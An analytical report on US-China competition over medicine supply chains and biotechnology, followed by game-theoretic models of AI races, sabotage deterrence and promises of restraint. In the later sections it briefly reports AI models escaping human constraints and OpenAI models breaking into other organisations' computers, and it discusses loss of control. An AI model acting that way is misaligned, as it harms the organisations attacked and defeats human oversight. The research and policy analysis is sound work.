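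China won this position on price. Its companies expanded enormously from the late 1990s, and the price of penicillin G fell too low for most Western producers to keep making it. The last American plant closed in 2004 and the last German one in 2017. Sandoz's plant at Kundl in Austria still carries out every step of production, and about half the boxes of penicillin used in Europe come from it directly or indirectly.

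*The Pharma Choke Point*, a June 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Doshi and Kosloff, estimates what would happen if China restricted exports of both 6-APA and amoxicillin powder.

| Chinese restriction | World supply of amoxicillin powder left | Time until shortages peak |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent cut | about 80 per cent | 6 to 9 months |
| 50 per cent cut | about 60 per cent | 5.5 to 8.5 months |
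| Complete ban | about 20 per cent | 4.5 to 7.5 months |

The delay comes from stocks. Capsule makers usually hold three to six months of powder, wholesalers hold a month of finished medicine and pharmacies hold about two weeks, which adds up to the 4.5 to 7.5 months in the last row. Prices would rise before the shortage began, and panic buying could make it begin sooner.

Stocks would run out long before a country could replace the supply. Doshi and Kosloff estimate that building a complete domestic supply chain would take five to ten years. If stocks lasted six months, a country would have to get through at least four and a half years on rationing, other antibiotics and what Kundl could spare. Emergency imports can also be slow. In one penicillin shortage, the US regulator took nearly nine months to authorise them.

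India's experience shows why companies hesitate to build a replacement. The Indian company Aurobindo opened a plant for penicillin G and 6-APA in 2024 with heavy government subsidies. A fire soon shut it, and by the time it restarted in 2025, Chinese producers had begun cutting prices for these ingredients by 40 to 50 per cent. A new plant therefore needs a buyer who will keep paying more than the Chinese price, probably for many years.

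### How much of the medicine supply depends on China

Antibiotics are an extreme case of American dependence on Chinese ingredients. Across all American medicines, estimates of the share containing a Chinese active ingredient range from 8 to 47 per cent, and Brookings' *US drug supply chain exposure to China* (2025) puts it at perhaps a quarter of the volume sold.

Some of the high estimates are wrong because they count all of India's ingredients as imports. Indian companies make about 65 per cent of the generic pills sold in the United States, and about 70 per cent of the active ingredients that India imports come from China. Multiplying the two gives about 46 per cent. But India imports only about a third of the ingredients it needs and makes the rest, so the share of American generic pills that come through India with a Chinese ingredient is closer to 15 per cent (0.65 × 0.70 × 0.33).

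Brookings also disputes the claim that China controls 80 to 90 per cent of the world's active ingredients, which seems to have begun as an unverified figure about antibiotics alone. CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report* similarly claims that up to 90 per cent of the most widely used medicines in the United States come from China, which is very hard to reconcile with the figure of a quarter.

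Dependence on China is greater further up the supply chain. Nearly 41 per cent of the starting chemicals for US-approved active ingredients come only from China, according to Doshi and Kosloff. European and even Indian companies gradually handed China many of the steps that involve highly toxic materials or reactions that can run out of control. If a government subsidises a new factory for active ingredients, the factory may still have to buy its chemicals from China.

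Rechenberg and Triglavcanin find that China supplies 67 per cent of the antibiotic ingredients that the EU and its neighbours in the European Free Trade Association import. India and China together supply 77 per cent of their imported finished antibiotics. The figures don't cover the UK. As with India, they are shares of imports, so they leave out what European factories make for themselves. They also leave out Chinese chemicals in the ingredients that Europe buys from other countries. The study recommends tariffs, and a lobby group for American producers has also issued it, but the trade figures come from official statistics.

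It is unclear whether Beijing would use this power. It halted shipments of rare-earth metals to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and its export controls temporarily shut a Ford factory in Chicago in 2025. The Chinese economist Li Daokui said in 2019 that if China reduced its exports of vitamins and antibiotic ingredients, "the medical systems of some developed countries will not work". But Brookings found no American drug shortage in 20 years that export restrictions appeared to have caused.

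Amoxicillin would also be hard to withhold from the United States alone, because the Chinese ingredient mostly arrives in capsules made in India. Beijing would have to cut off everyone who buys from India, or persuade India to stop selling to Americans. An accidental shortage may be more likely than a deliberate one. In 2016, an explosion at one Chinese plant caused a worldwide shortage of the hospital antibiotic piperacillin-tazobactam, because no other plant made a key ingredient.

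### Contract manufacturing and biological data

Many companies that invent medicines have no factory to make them. They hire contractors, and Chinese ones such as WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics are fast and cheap. In a survey by an American trade group, 79 per cent of US biopharmaceutical companies used Chinese contractors for at least part of their manufacturing. A company with one small contract counts the same as one that couldn't operate without China, so the figure is a poor measure of how much damage a cut-off would do.

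Dependence on a contractor is most serious for biologics, which are medicines made by living cells. A small change in how the cells grow can change the drug, and a new plant for antibodies can take up to eight years to build. Doshi and Kosloff report that the Chinese contractor WuXi Biologics added about 209 projects in 2025, roughly half from American clients. Switching contractors gets harder for a client as its drug advances through trials. Congress restricted federal business with some Chinese suppliers in December 2025, but private companies can still hire many of them.

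Research also has a bottleneck, because three companies supply about 86 per cent of the custom DNA that laboratories order. One of them, GenScript, is Chinese, and the other two, Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, have a large presence in China.

Biological data could give a country a different kind of advantage. Researchers compare the genes and medical records of large numbers of people to find which genes affect a disease, and so which proteins a drug might target. According to FDD's *China's State Support and Pricing Practices in the Biotechnology Sector* (2026), testimony from a hawkish American think tank, China has collected vast amounts of genetic data and samples while restricting foreign access to them. Chinese companies can therefore train AI on material that foreign companies can't use. But refusing to share data takes nothing away from foreign hospitals, and other countries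 can collect their own, so data looks more like a research advantage that builds slowly than a means of coercion.

### Income and rules from new medicines

Besides supplying ingredients, China now sells its own inventions. In a typical licensing deal, a foreign company pays a Chinese one for the right to develop and sell a drug outside China. Doshi and Kosloff put Chinese licensing at $137.7 billion in 2025, ten times the 2021 figure.

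European companies are among the biggest buyers. AstraZeneca, based in Cambridge, has committed more than $16 billion to Chinese partnerships since the start of 2025 (Fidler, 2025, *Drugs from China are reshaping biotech. Track the licensing deals here*). In October 2026, Switzerland's Roche agreed a deal with Hansoh worth up to $15 billion (Waldron, 2026, *Roche returns to China’s ADC powerhouse Hansoh for $15B biobucks pact*). A month earlier, Denmark's Novo Nordisk had agreed to pay up to $2.6 billion for an obesity drug that nobody had yet tested in people. These headline figures are maximums, and a buyer pays most of the money only if the drug succeeds.

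Licensing brings China income and experience, but it also gives foreigners control of the drug. Once Novo Nordisk holds the rights and can make the medicine in Denmark, Beijing can't withhold it from Danish patients. Foreign investors also profit. *This week in charts* (Fidler, 2026) describes companies built around Chinese medicines quickly being taken over or listed on the stock market. This arrangement could change if Chinese companies begin selling directly abroad, or if Beijing discourages licensing. *Amid a flurry of biotech deals, China looks to keep innovation* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a new regulatory route, meant to bring advanced treatments to Chinese patients sooner, may alter the terms for foreign companies.

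The rules for new drugs still favour the United States. Americans pay high prices for new drugs, so companies everywhere design trials to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2017 China joined the main international body for drug standards, which the FDA had helped found. For now, Chinese companies that want to earn the most money have to follow standards that others largely wrote.

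### Crops, materials and armed forces

China has to feed a very large population from strained and often contaminated soil. It invests in crop engineering partly to reduce food imports, according to FDD. If the work succeeds, foreign governments would find it harder to pressure China by withholding grain or soybeans. Engineered microbes could also make chemicals that a country now imports, and in 2023 Beijing encouraged companies to produce 32 such molecules. Both technologies would mostly protect China from other countries' power. China would gain power abroad only if farmers or factories elsewhere came to rely on Chinese seeds or microbes, and there is much less evidence of that than of reliance on Chinese antibiotics.

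Armies need antibiotics, vaccines and blood, and might one day use living cells to make fuel or explosives near the front. China's armed forces describe biotechnology as a new domain of "military struggle". Some Americans warn of genetically enhanced soldiers, but this remains speculation. Weapons are the most dangerous military use of biology, though FDD thinks China is probably not developing offensive ones.

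### The American commission's warnings

The most influential case for treating biotechnology as a race comes from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created in 2022. Its report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (April 2025), based on two years of work and more than 1,800 consultations, concluded that the United States had three years to act or might fall behind for good. It called for at least $15 billion over five years to attract private capital, along with a White House coordination office, simpler regulation and a network of shared factories.

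The commission expects China to acquire foreign inventions, produce them at scale and then cut off supply. It illustrates this with a story in which Shanghai researchers find a cure for cancer. During a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing withholds the drug, and American crowds demand that their government abandon the island.

The December follow-up, NSCEB's *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025), warned that the time left to act was running out faster than expected. It reported that Chinese companies' share of large licensing deals had risen from 5 per cent in 2022 to 42 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, and that China had registered more than 7,100 clinical trials in 2024, against about 6,000 for the United States. The licensing figures compare a full year with a single quarter, so the true rise may be less steep, though it is plainly large.

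The same assessment describes China's strategy. From 2015, the government cleared a backlog of drug applications and gave faster reviews to drugs that were new to the world, not just to China. Since 2018, a company has been able to start a trial if the regulator raises no objection within a set period. Hospitals can run small early studies under lighter rules, which lets a start-up show investors results from human trials sooner. A 2019 reform let companies sell a drug without owning the factory that makes it. State-backed funds invest for the long term, and local governments place laboratories and factories close together.

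NSCEB accepts that observers generally see China's funding and commercialisation policies as fair, but it accuses China of stealing intellectual property and selling at artificially low prices. Some of the evidence for this is weak. One person told the commission that every innovative American company has a Chinese "shadow" copying its work, a claim its staff couldn't verify.

In June 2026, NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China* compared what the two governments had done since the original warning.

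| Area | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | None yet, but a bill before Congress | A priority for 20 years, renewed in the 2026 five-year plan |
| Regulation | Bills to speed up approval | Faster trials and approvals after the reforms of the 2010s |
| Factories | $400 million for shared sites, none yet operating | Partnerships with 43 companies to build pilot plants |
| Investment | A bill for a public investment fund | State guidance funds and a new national venture fund |
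| Data | Bills to collect data and make it usable by AI | A plan for national data resources to train AI |

The comparison may overstate how much of the commission's programme China is carrying out, because much of the Chinese column consists of plans and targets, which don't always produce working factories. The American column also leaves out a good deal, since by January 2026 Congress and the president had already enacted 21 provisions reflecting the commission's advice.

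Congress set up the commission to recommend ways of strengthening American leadership, so the commission counts a Chinese success as an American loss. But if a Chinese company invents a better cancer drug and sells it for less, the UK's National Health Service, for example, can treat more people. ChinaTalk's *A Biotech Strategy Toolkit* criticises the commission for using "biotech" too broadly and not separating medicines from agriculture.

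The cancer story also depends on no other country being able to make the cure. That is doubtful, because drug patents disclose what the drug is and governments can override a patent in an emergency. Copying a simple pill is fairly easy, though a complicated cell therapy might take years. Health services can also stockpile medicines, which they can't do with answers from an AI model on someone else's computers. Foreign users had no such reserve when the US government ordered Anthropic to end their access in June 2026.

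A customer who loses access to the best AI model can switch to an open-weight one that is a few months behind, but replacing the world's main source of 6-APA could take most of a decade. Governments have longer to react to a medicine cut-off than to the loss of an AI model, but they have to start building alternative production before the cut-off happens.

### Who leads now

Clinical trials give the clearest measure. Phase I trials test whether a new drug is safe, usually in a small number of people, while Phases II and III test whether it works. Verst (2026), who gave evidence to Congress for the trial company IQVIA, said that China had 31 per cent of Phase I trial starts in 2025 and the United States had 27 per cent. IQVIA (2026) finds the United States still ahead in Phases II and III. Most of China's early trials are run by Chinese companies developing their own drugs, so China's share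 doesn't mean that foreign companies rely on it for testing.

Western Europe's share of "trial country uses" was 17 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2019, though at 27 per cent it was still the largest of any region, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). This measure favours Europe, because a trial with hospitals in six European countries counts six times, while a trial in six Chinese cities counts once. IQVIA Institute also found that companies based in China and Europe started fewer trials in 2025 than in 2024, while American and Japanese companies started more. China's rise is therefore less smooth than the commission suggests.

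According to the market report *China's Evolution in Global Drug Development and Clinical Trials*, the UK, France, Germany, Italy and Spain together account for 11 per cent of drugs in development, barely half China's share.

| Measure | The two rivals | UK and EU |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I trial starts, 2025 (Verst) | China 31%, US 27% | Europe in relative decline |
| Drugs in development (*China's Evolution in Global Drug Development and Clinical Trials*) | US 40%, China 20% | 11% for the five largest countries |
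| Late-stage antibody programmes (Doshi and Kosloff) | Chinese companies about 32 of 55 | Part of the remaining 23 or so |
| Capacity to make 6-APA (Rechenberg and Triglavcanin) | China about 90% | One large plant, in Austria |

Research output is harder to compare. An Australian think tank that tracks how concentrated research expertise is in one country gives synthetic DNA its highest rating for the risk of a Chinese monopoly. In June 2025, Harvard's Belfer Center still put the United States narrowly ahead in biotechnology overall, NBC DFW reported. Across these measures, China leads in ingredients and early trials, while the United States leads in later trials and the total number of drugs in development. The UK and the EU have strong companies but a shrinking share of the work.

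### AI in drug and protein design

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and changing what it does. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and scientists once needed months or years of laboratory work to work out one shape. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, and scientists have used such tools to predict hundreds of millions of shapes. A chemist can then use a computer to search for small molecules that fit into a pocket on the protein.

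Other programs design new proteins. A researcher describes the shape that would bind to a target, and the program proposes chains of amino acids that should fold into that shape. The laboratory orders DNA that encodes the best candidates, puts it into cells and tests the proteins the cells make. The results help improve the next round of designs.

Faster design shortens only part of drug development, as in other research that needs physical experiments. If AI cut four years of laboratory work to one, a drug might still need eight years of trials and review. Reducing the share of drugs that fail in trials could matter more. If one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches patients, a company has to test an average of ten for each success, and raising the rate to one in five would halve that number.

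Early evidence from the IQVIA Institute suggests that AI-driven programmes at small companies succeed more often, although these companies may have chosen easier problems. But AI has not made drug development faster overall. Trials took longer in 2025, the gap between one trial and the next grew by three months, and half of trials took more than 16 months to recruit patients.

The contests over AI and biotechnology therefore overlap but remain separate. An American lead in AI could produce better drug candidates, but China's quick early trials become more valuable when there are more candidates to test. An AI lead of a few months also matters little when eight years of trials follow, because a rival can catch up several times before the trials end.

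Chinese and American companies also work together. China Daily's *Sino-US firms team up to advance drug research* (2026) describes them combining AI with pharmaceutical expertise, although China Daily is a state newspaper and has reason to stress cooperation. China also has its own developers of AI for biotechnology, including BioMap, which Baidu's chief executive founded.

AI could deepen some of the dependence on China. A company that designs thousands of proteins with an American AI model has to order thousands of pieces of DNA to test the designs, and one of the three main suppliers is Chinese.

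## Why rivals race and how racing raises the danger

A government that thinks a rival could use AI or biotechnology to gain power over it has a reason to hurry, and once it hurries, the rival has the same reason. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. A state that feels unsafe builds up its strength. Its neighbours can't be sure what it intends, so they build up theirs, and the first state ends up poorer and no safer. This can happen even if none of them wants to attack.

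The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A border fortress alarms few people because it can't be moved to attack another country. AI's defensive and offensive uses are much harder to tell apart. The same model can find a software flaw for an engineer to repair or for a spy to exploit, and in a satellite photograph a data centre training a medical model looks just like one training a hacking model. It is less clear that AI makes attack easier than defence, since defenders can use it too.

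A race dynamic can develop when each state fears that a rival will get a technology first, and so moves faster or takes more risk. With AI, the extra risk could fall on everyone, because a developer can save time by testing less, and many researchers think people could lose control of a very capable model.

### A simple model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

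A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, a measure of how much the team minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can do one of two things:

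- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower then gets 1 − *e*, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, so this option is worth about *s* − Δ.

Overtaking is better for the follower if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore can't go above Δ/*e* without tempting the follower to overtake. It has no reason to go lower, because it is already winning and would only make a disaster more likely. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader chooses

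*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*),

which matches the result that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and there is an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. At that safety level, the follower gets 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 by letting the leader win and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 by overtaking, so it gains nothing by cutting corners. The lead and the technology are the same in both cases, but the teams mind losing much less in the second. In both cases, the leader takes risks because of a follower that never builds anything.

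Armstrong and colleagues also examined races with more teams and different amounts of information. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
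| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team knows all of them | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the danger in every row, mainly because the best team usually has a smaller lead when there are more competitors. But extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

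Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in the model. A team that doesn't know its position in the race might cut safety without gaining anything, because it might have won or lost anyway. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. But more information doesn't always increase the danger, since with enmity of 0.5, full information is safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

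Armstrong and colleagues present this as a simple model and list omissions such as rough estimates of a rival's capability, different levels of enmity between different teams and a race that unfolds over time. Teams in the model also can't make an agreement and check that the others keep it. Safety always slows a team down, although a real company may need a reliable AI model before anyone will buy it. Every payoff lies between 0 for a disaster and 1 for a win, with no separate measure of how bad a disaster would be, so it is hard to study what happens as governments come to fear disaster more.

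### What later models change

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1. The loss from a catastrophe is a separate variable, *C*, which can be far more than 1.

The effect is easiest to see in a simplified version where the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and a state that races always beats one that pauses. Victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause has an 85% chance of victory and a 15% chance of catastrophe, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. This is more than 0.5 only if *C* is less than about 2.33. So neither government gains by breaking the pause if both think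 a catastrophe would be at least two and a third times as bad as victory would be good.

If the rival is already racing, however, a state gains nothing by pausing alone. The risk of catastrophe is still 15 per cent, and its own chance of winning falls to zero. A mutual pause and a mutual race are then both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the two governments trust each other. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust. They also find three others:

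- In Preemption, both states race because they fear defeat more than catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause because racing looks suicidal.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses but the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

A pause is easier to sustain if winning the race would bring less advantage over the loser, or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a pause at present but that fear of catastrophe is growing. Much of their evidence that fear is growing comes from open letters and American opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

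Companies face a related problem, because each gets the whole benefit of reaching more advanced AI earlier but bears only part of the risk it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies moving from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, companies that race take 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much compute they use to make models more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent.

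Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model until racing companies matched those figures, so these probabilities are not forecasts. The comparisons between policies are more useful. Making every company spend a quarter of its compute on safety, up from 5 per cent, only reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent, because the companies still race. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down less than it does, and the benefit is much smaller than under a rule that binds everyone.

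Gan also finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, because none could get ahead by rushing. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information can make a race more dangerous, since the teams in their model learn who is ahead but can't use each other's methods. Real companies that release their models still keep much of their research private and publish the rest late.

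The timing of an agreement could matter too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. In one possible outcome, evenly matched companies both pause when their technology is slightly beyond what is safe, but race when it is far beyond. A race is still possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can. Gan adds that in a model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, companies find it harder to keep to a slow pace when they can hide their capabilities. Secrecy may make a single race between strangers less intense, but it also makes a promise to slow down much harder to check.

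There is some evidence that people behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players tended to choose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and also responded to their opponent's last move. Nobody in the game faced a real catastrophe, so it is weak evidence about how a president or a chief executive would act. Still, it suggests that the side that is behind may be the most tempted to take risks.

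### Are the United States and China racing?

The American government openly describes AI development as a race. In its July 2025 AI plan, whose title begins "Winning the Race", the Trump administration argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It proposed to win by loosening regulation, building data centres and power supplies quickly, and exporting American AI to allies.

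It has kept to that approach despite growing public alarm. On 29 September 2026, the chip designer Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed a safety pact called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. As Gan points out, the accord contains no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

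Chinese officials describe their aims differently. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on using AI and aims for more than 90 per cent take-up of AI devices and agents by 2030. Abroad, China presents AI as something for all countries to develop and govern together. Asia Times reported that China agreed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. China has fewer chips than the United States, so it also has a practical interest in sharing.

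China's official discussion of AI now includes the fear of losing control of it. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement by AI, could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thought no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about this danger. The essay doesn't set policy, and Beijing has an interest in persuading other countries that American companies are reckless. But the Party doesn't usually let its main theory journal publish alarming claims about a favoured industry by accident. If China's leaders share the fear, they would regard catastrophe as worse, which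 makes a pause easier to sustain in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

The two governments have taken small steps to work together. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, they agreed to create a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Such a channel could directly ease the security dilemma by letting one side explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack.

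Neither government has accepted a limit on what it builds. Trump wanted to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). Within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying the new dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

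Neither government has defined what winning would mean, which is partly why it is hard to say whether this is a race. AI Frontiers distinguishes three possible goals: gaining a military advantage, selling AI to the rest of the world, and using access to AI to bind other countries to the state that supplies it. A race for a decisive weapon would call for secrecy, but Chinese companies give away models close to the frontier. Giving them away fits a contest for customers and influence much better, although it may also be a way for China to compensate for its weak position in chips.

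*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion on what advanced AI would do into three groups. Some expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate all others, some expect humanity to lose control of it, and the rest expect a powerful but more ordinary technology that replaces a lot of human work. Racing makes most sense to the first group. The second group thinks such a race would end badly for everyone, including the winner. The third group sees no point at which the race would be won, only industries in which it is useful to be strong.

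Companies offer the clearest evidence of a race. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, slowed only by money and physical limits. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched more independent AI products. *The New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company. Some months after those warnings, its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. According to Basu, Anthropic's draft prospectus laid out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

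The companies have also shown some reluctance to race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants frontier development to slow down and called the accord only "a start". OpenAI said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could make safety decisions with confidence, though it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Both companies' closest competitors are American, so they would probably hurry even if China had no AI industry. In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, which American opponents of a pause cite as proof that China would carry on.

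Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that talk of a race can create one. He sees little evidence that China's government has been racing for superintelligence in the way Americans often describe. But if American politicians and executives keep saying that the United States must build it first to dominate everyone else, Chinese officials may believe them and start a crash programme. Americans can then point to that programme as proof that they were right. Companies can also use the idea of a race to argue against regulation.

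Ó hÉigeartaigh takes the underlying fear seriously, and Amadori and colleagues quote him as accepting that AI might one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. Chinese officials may also be responding to American actions more than to speeches. Asia Times reported that, according to Chinese commentators, tighter American controls will only make Chinese companies work harder to become self-sufficient. Public evidence of a secret programme would probably be scarce whether or not the programme existed.

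Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes a rival more likely to race too, so a government that speeds up may lose the chance of a slower and safer contest. A government that treats its rival's behaviour as fixed may instead conclude, as in a prisoner's dilemma, that it has to race whatever the rival does. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing also leaves less time and money for safety research, makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on that research and encourages secrecy.

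On this evidence, companies are plainly racing each other, and the two states are competing widely over technology and markets. The case that both governments are racing for superintelligence is much weaker, especially for China. That could change quickly if either government became convinced that the other was about to develop it.

### The threat of sabotage

A state that expects to lose a race could try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that this threat could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state sought sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying, move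 on to cyberattacks to spoil a model's training, and finally bomb the data centres. Because each state would expect this response, none would try to gain sole control.

*Superintelligence Strategy* bases its argument on the fear that one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage. It compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. To make the threat of attacks on AI projects more stable, it recommends that governments build data centres away from cities, make clear what would trigger an attack and let rivals see enough to be reassured.

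There are several problems with the comparison to nuclear weapons:

- **Detection.** A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a rival might not notice that a company's latest model had begun to improve itself. There is also no obvious point at which an ordinary commercial project becomes a bid for domination.
- **Effectiveness.** Nuclear retaliation can destroy a country. Sabotage may only delay an AI project, because its owner can keep copies of the model in other places and its researchers still know how they built it.
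- **Escalation.** Bombing a data centre in Texas would be an act of war against a nuclear power, so the United States might doubt that China would do it.

These doubts interact. Suppose China's leaders think the United States will use AI to destroy their state, unless they attack first, with probability *p*. They think an attack would prevent this with probability *q* and start a nuclear war with probability *r*. If they consider nuclear war as bad as the destruction of their state, they gain by attacking only when *p* × *q* is greater than *r*. With *p* at 10 per cent and *q* at 50 per cent, they would attack only if they put the risk of nuclear war below 5 per cent. They would have to be unusually confident about all three numbers to take that chance.

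Quiet cyberattacks are easier to imagine, because they carry less risk of war and the attacker can deny them. They also deter less, because a company whose training run fails may not know whether to blame a spy or its own engineers. Experts disagree widely about the more violent possibilities. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) put Hendrycks and colleagues, who think preventive conflict is likely, at one extreme and researchers led by Burdette at the other.

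### Promises of restraint

If fear of the leader could start a war, reassuring rivals may make the leader safer. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it were able to. Researchers at the think tanks RAND and CSIS also discussed similar ideas in 2026. Patell and Guest think restraint benefits the United States, which would suffer badly in a war with China even if it won.

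A promise made today is hard to rely on because it has to hold after the balance of power has changed. A fine of $100 billion might deter the United States now but seem trivial once AI had made its economy many times larger. American intentions could also change if another president takes office, or if the same one becomes more ambitious when domination looks easy.

Patell and Guest compare several ways to make a promise more believable.

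| Measure | Why it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | The leader would damage its reputation by breaking them | A dominant state may no longer care about its reputation |
| Spending money up front | It suggests the leader is serious | An aggressive state would pay too, to avoid an early attack |
| Placing assets in another country's hands | The leader would lose them if it attacked | The assets may be worth too little, or the leader may take them back by force |
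| Building AI that refuses to help with an attack | It removes the option | Developers can't yet make refusals reliable, and rivals can't easily check them |

The weakness in the second row is a particular problem because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one by avoiding an early attack, since it gets the chance to dominate everyone later. It will therefore give up at least as much to look harmless, so its rivals can't tell from such sacrifices whether it is peaceful.

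The United States could start with more ordinary steps. It could hold regular talks, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that guide its AI models, give Congress more control over first strikes, and appoint officials with a record of restraint. Some steps like these could backfire. For example, if the Pentagon announced special rules for weapons designed by AI, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were coming soon.

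None of this would reassure a rival that was certain the United States would soon be able to destroy it and wanted to. But real governments are uncertain about both American capabilities and American intentions, so a modest change in their beliefs could be enough to keep them from attacking. In the earlier example, if American assurances cut *p* from 10 to 5 per cent, China's leaders would attack only if they put the risk of nuclear war below 2.5 per cent.

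### How a middle power could speed up or slow down the race

A middle power that builds its own frontier model adds another team to the race, but may not make it more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' full-information model, how safely the leader acts depends on its lead over the second-placed team. A European project a year behind the Americans would make no difference while Chinese companies were three months behind. If the project became a close second, it would shrink that lead and raise the danger. If it joined forces with another close competitor, there would be one team fewer.

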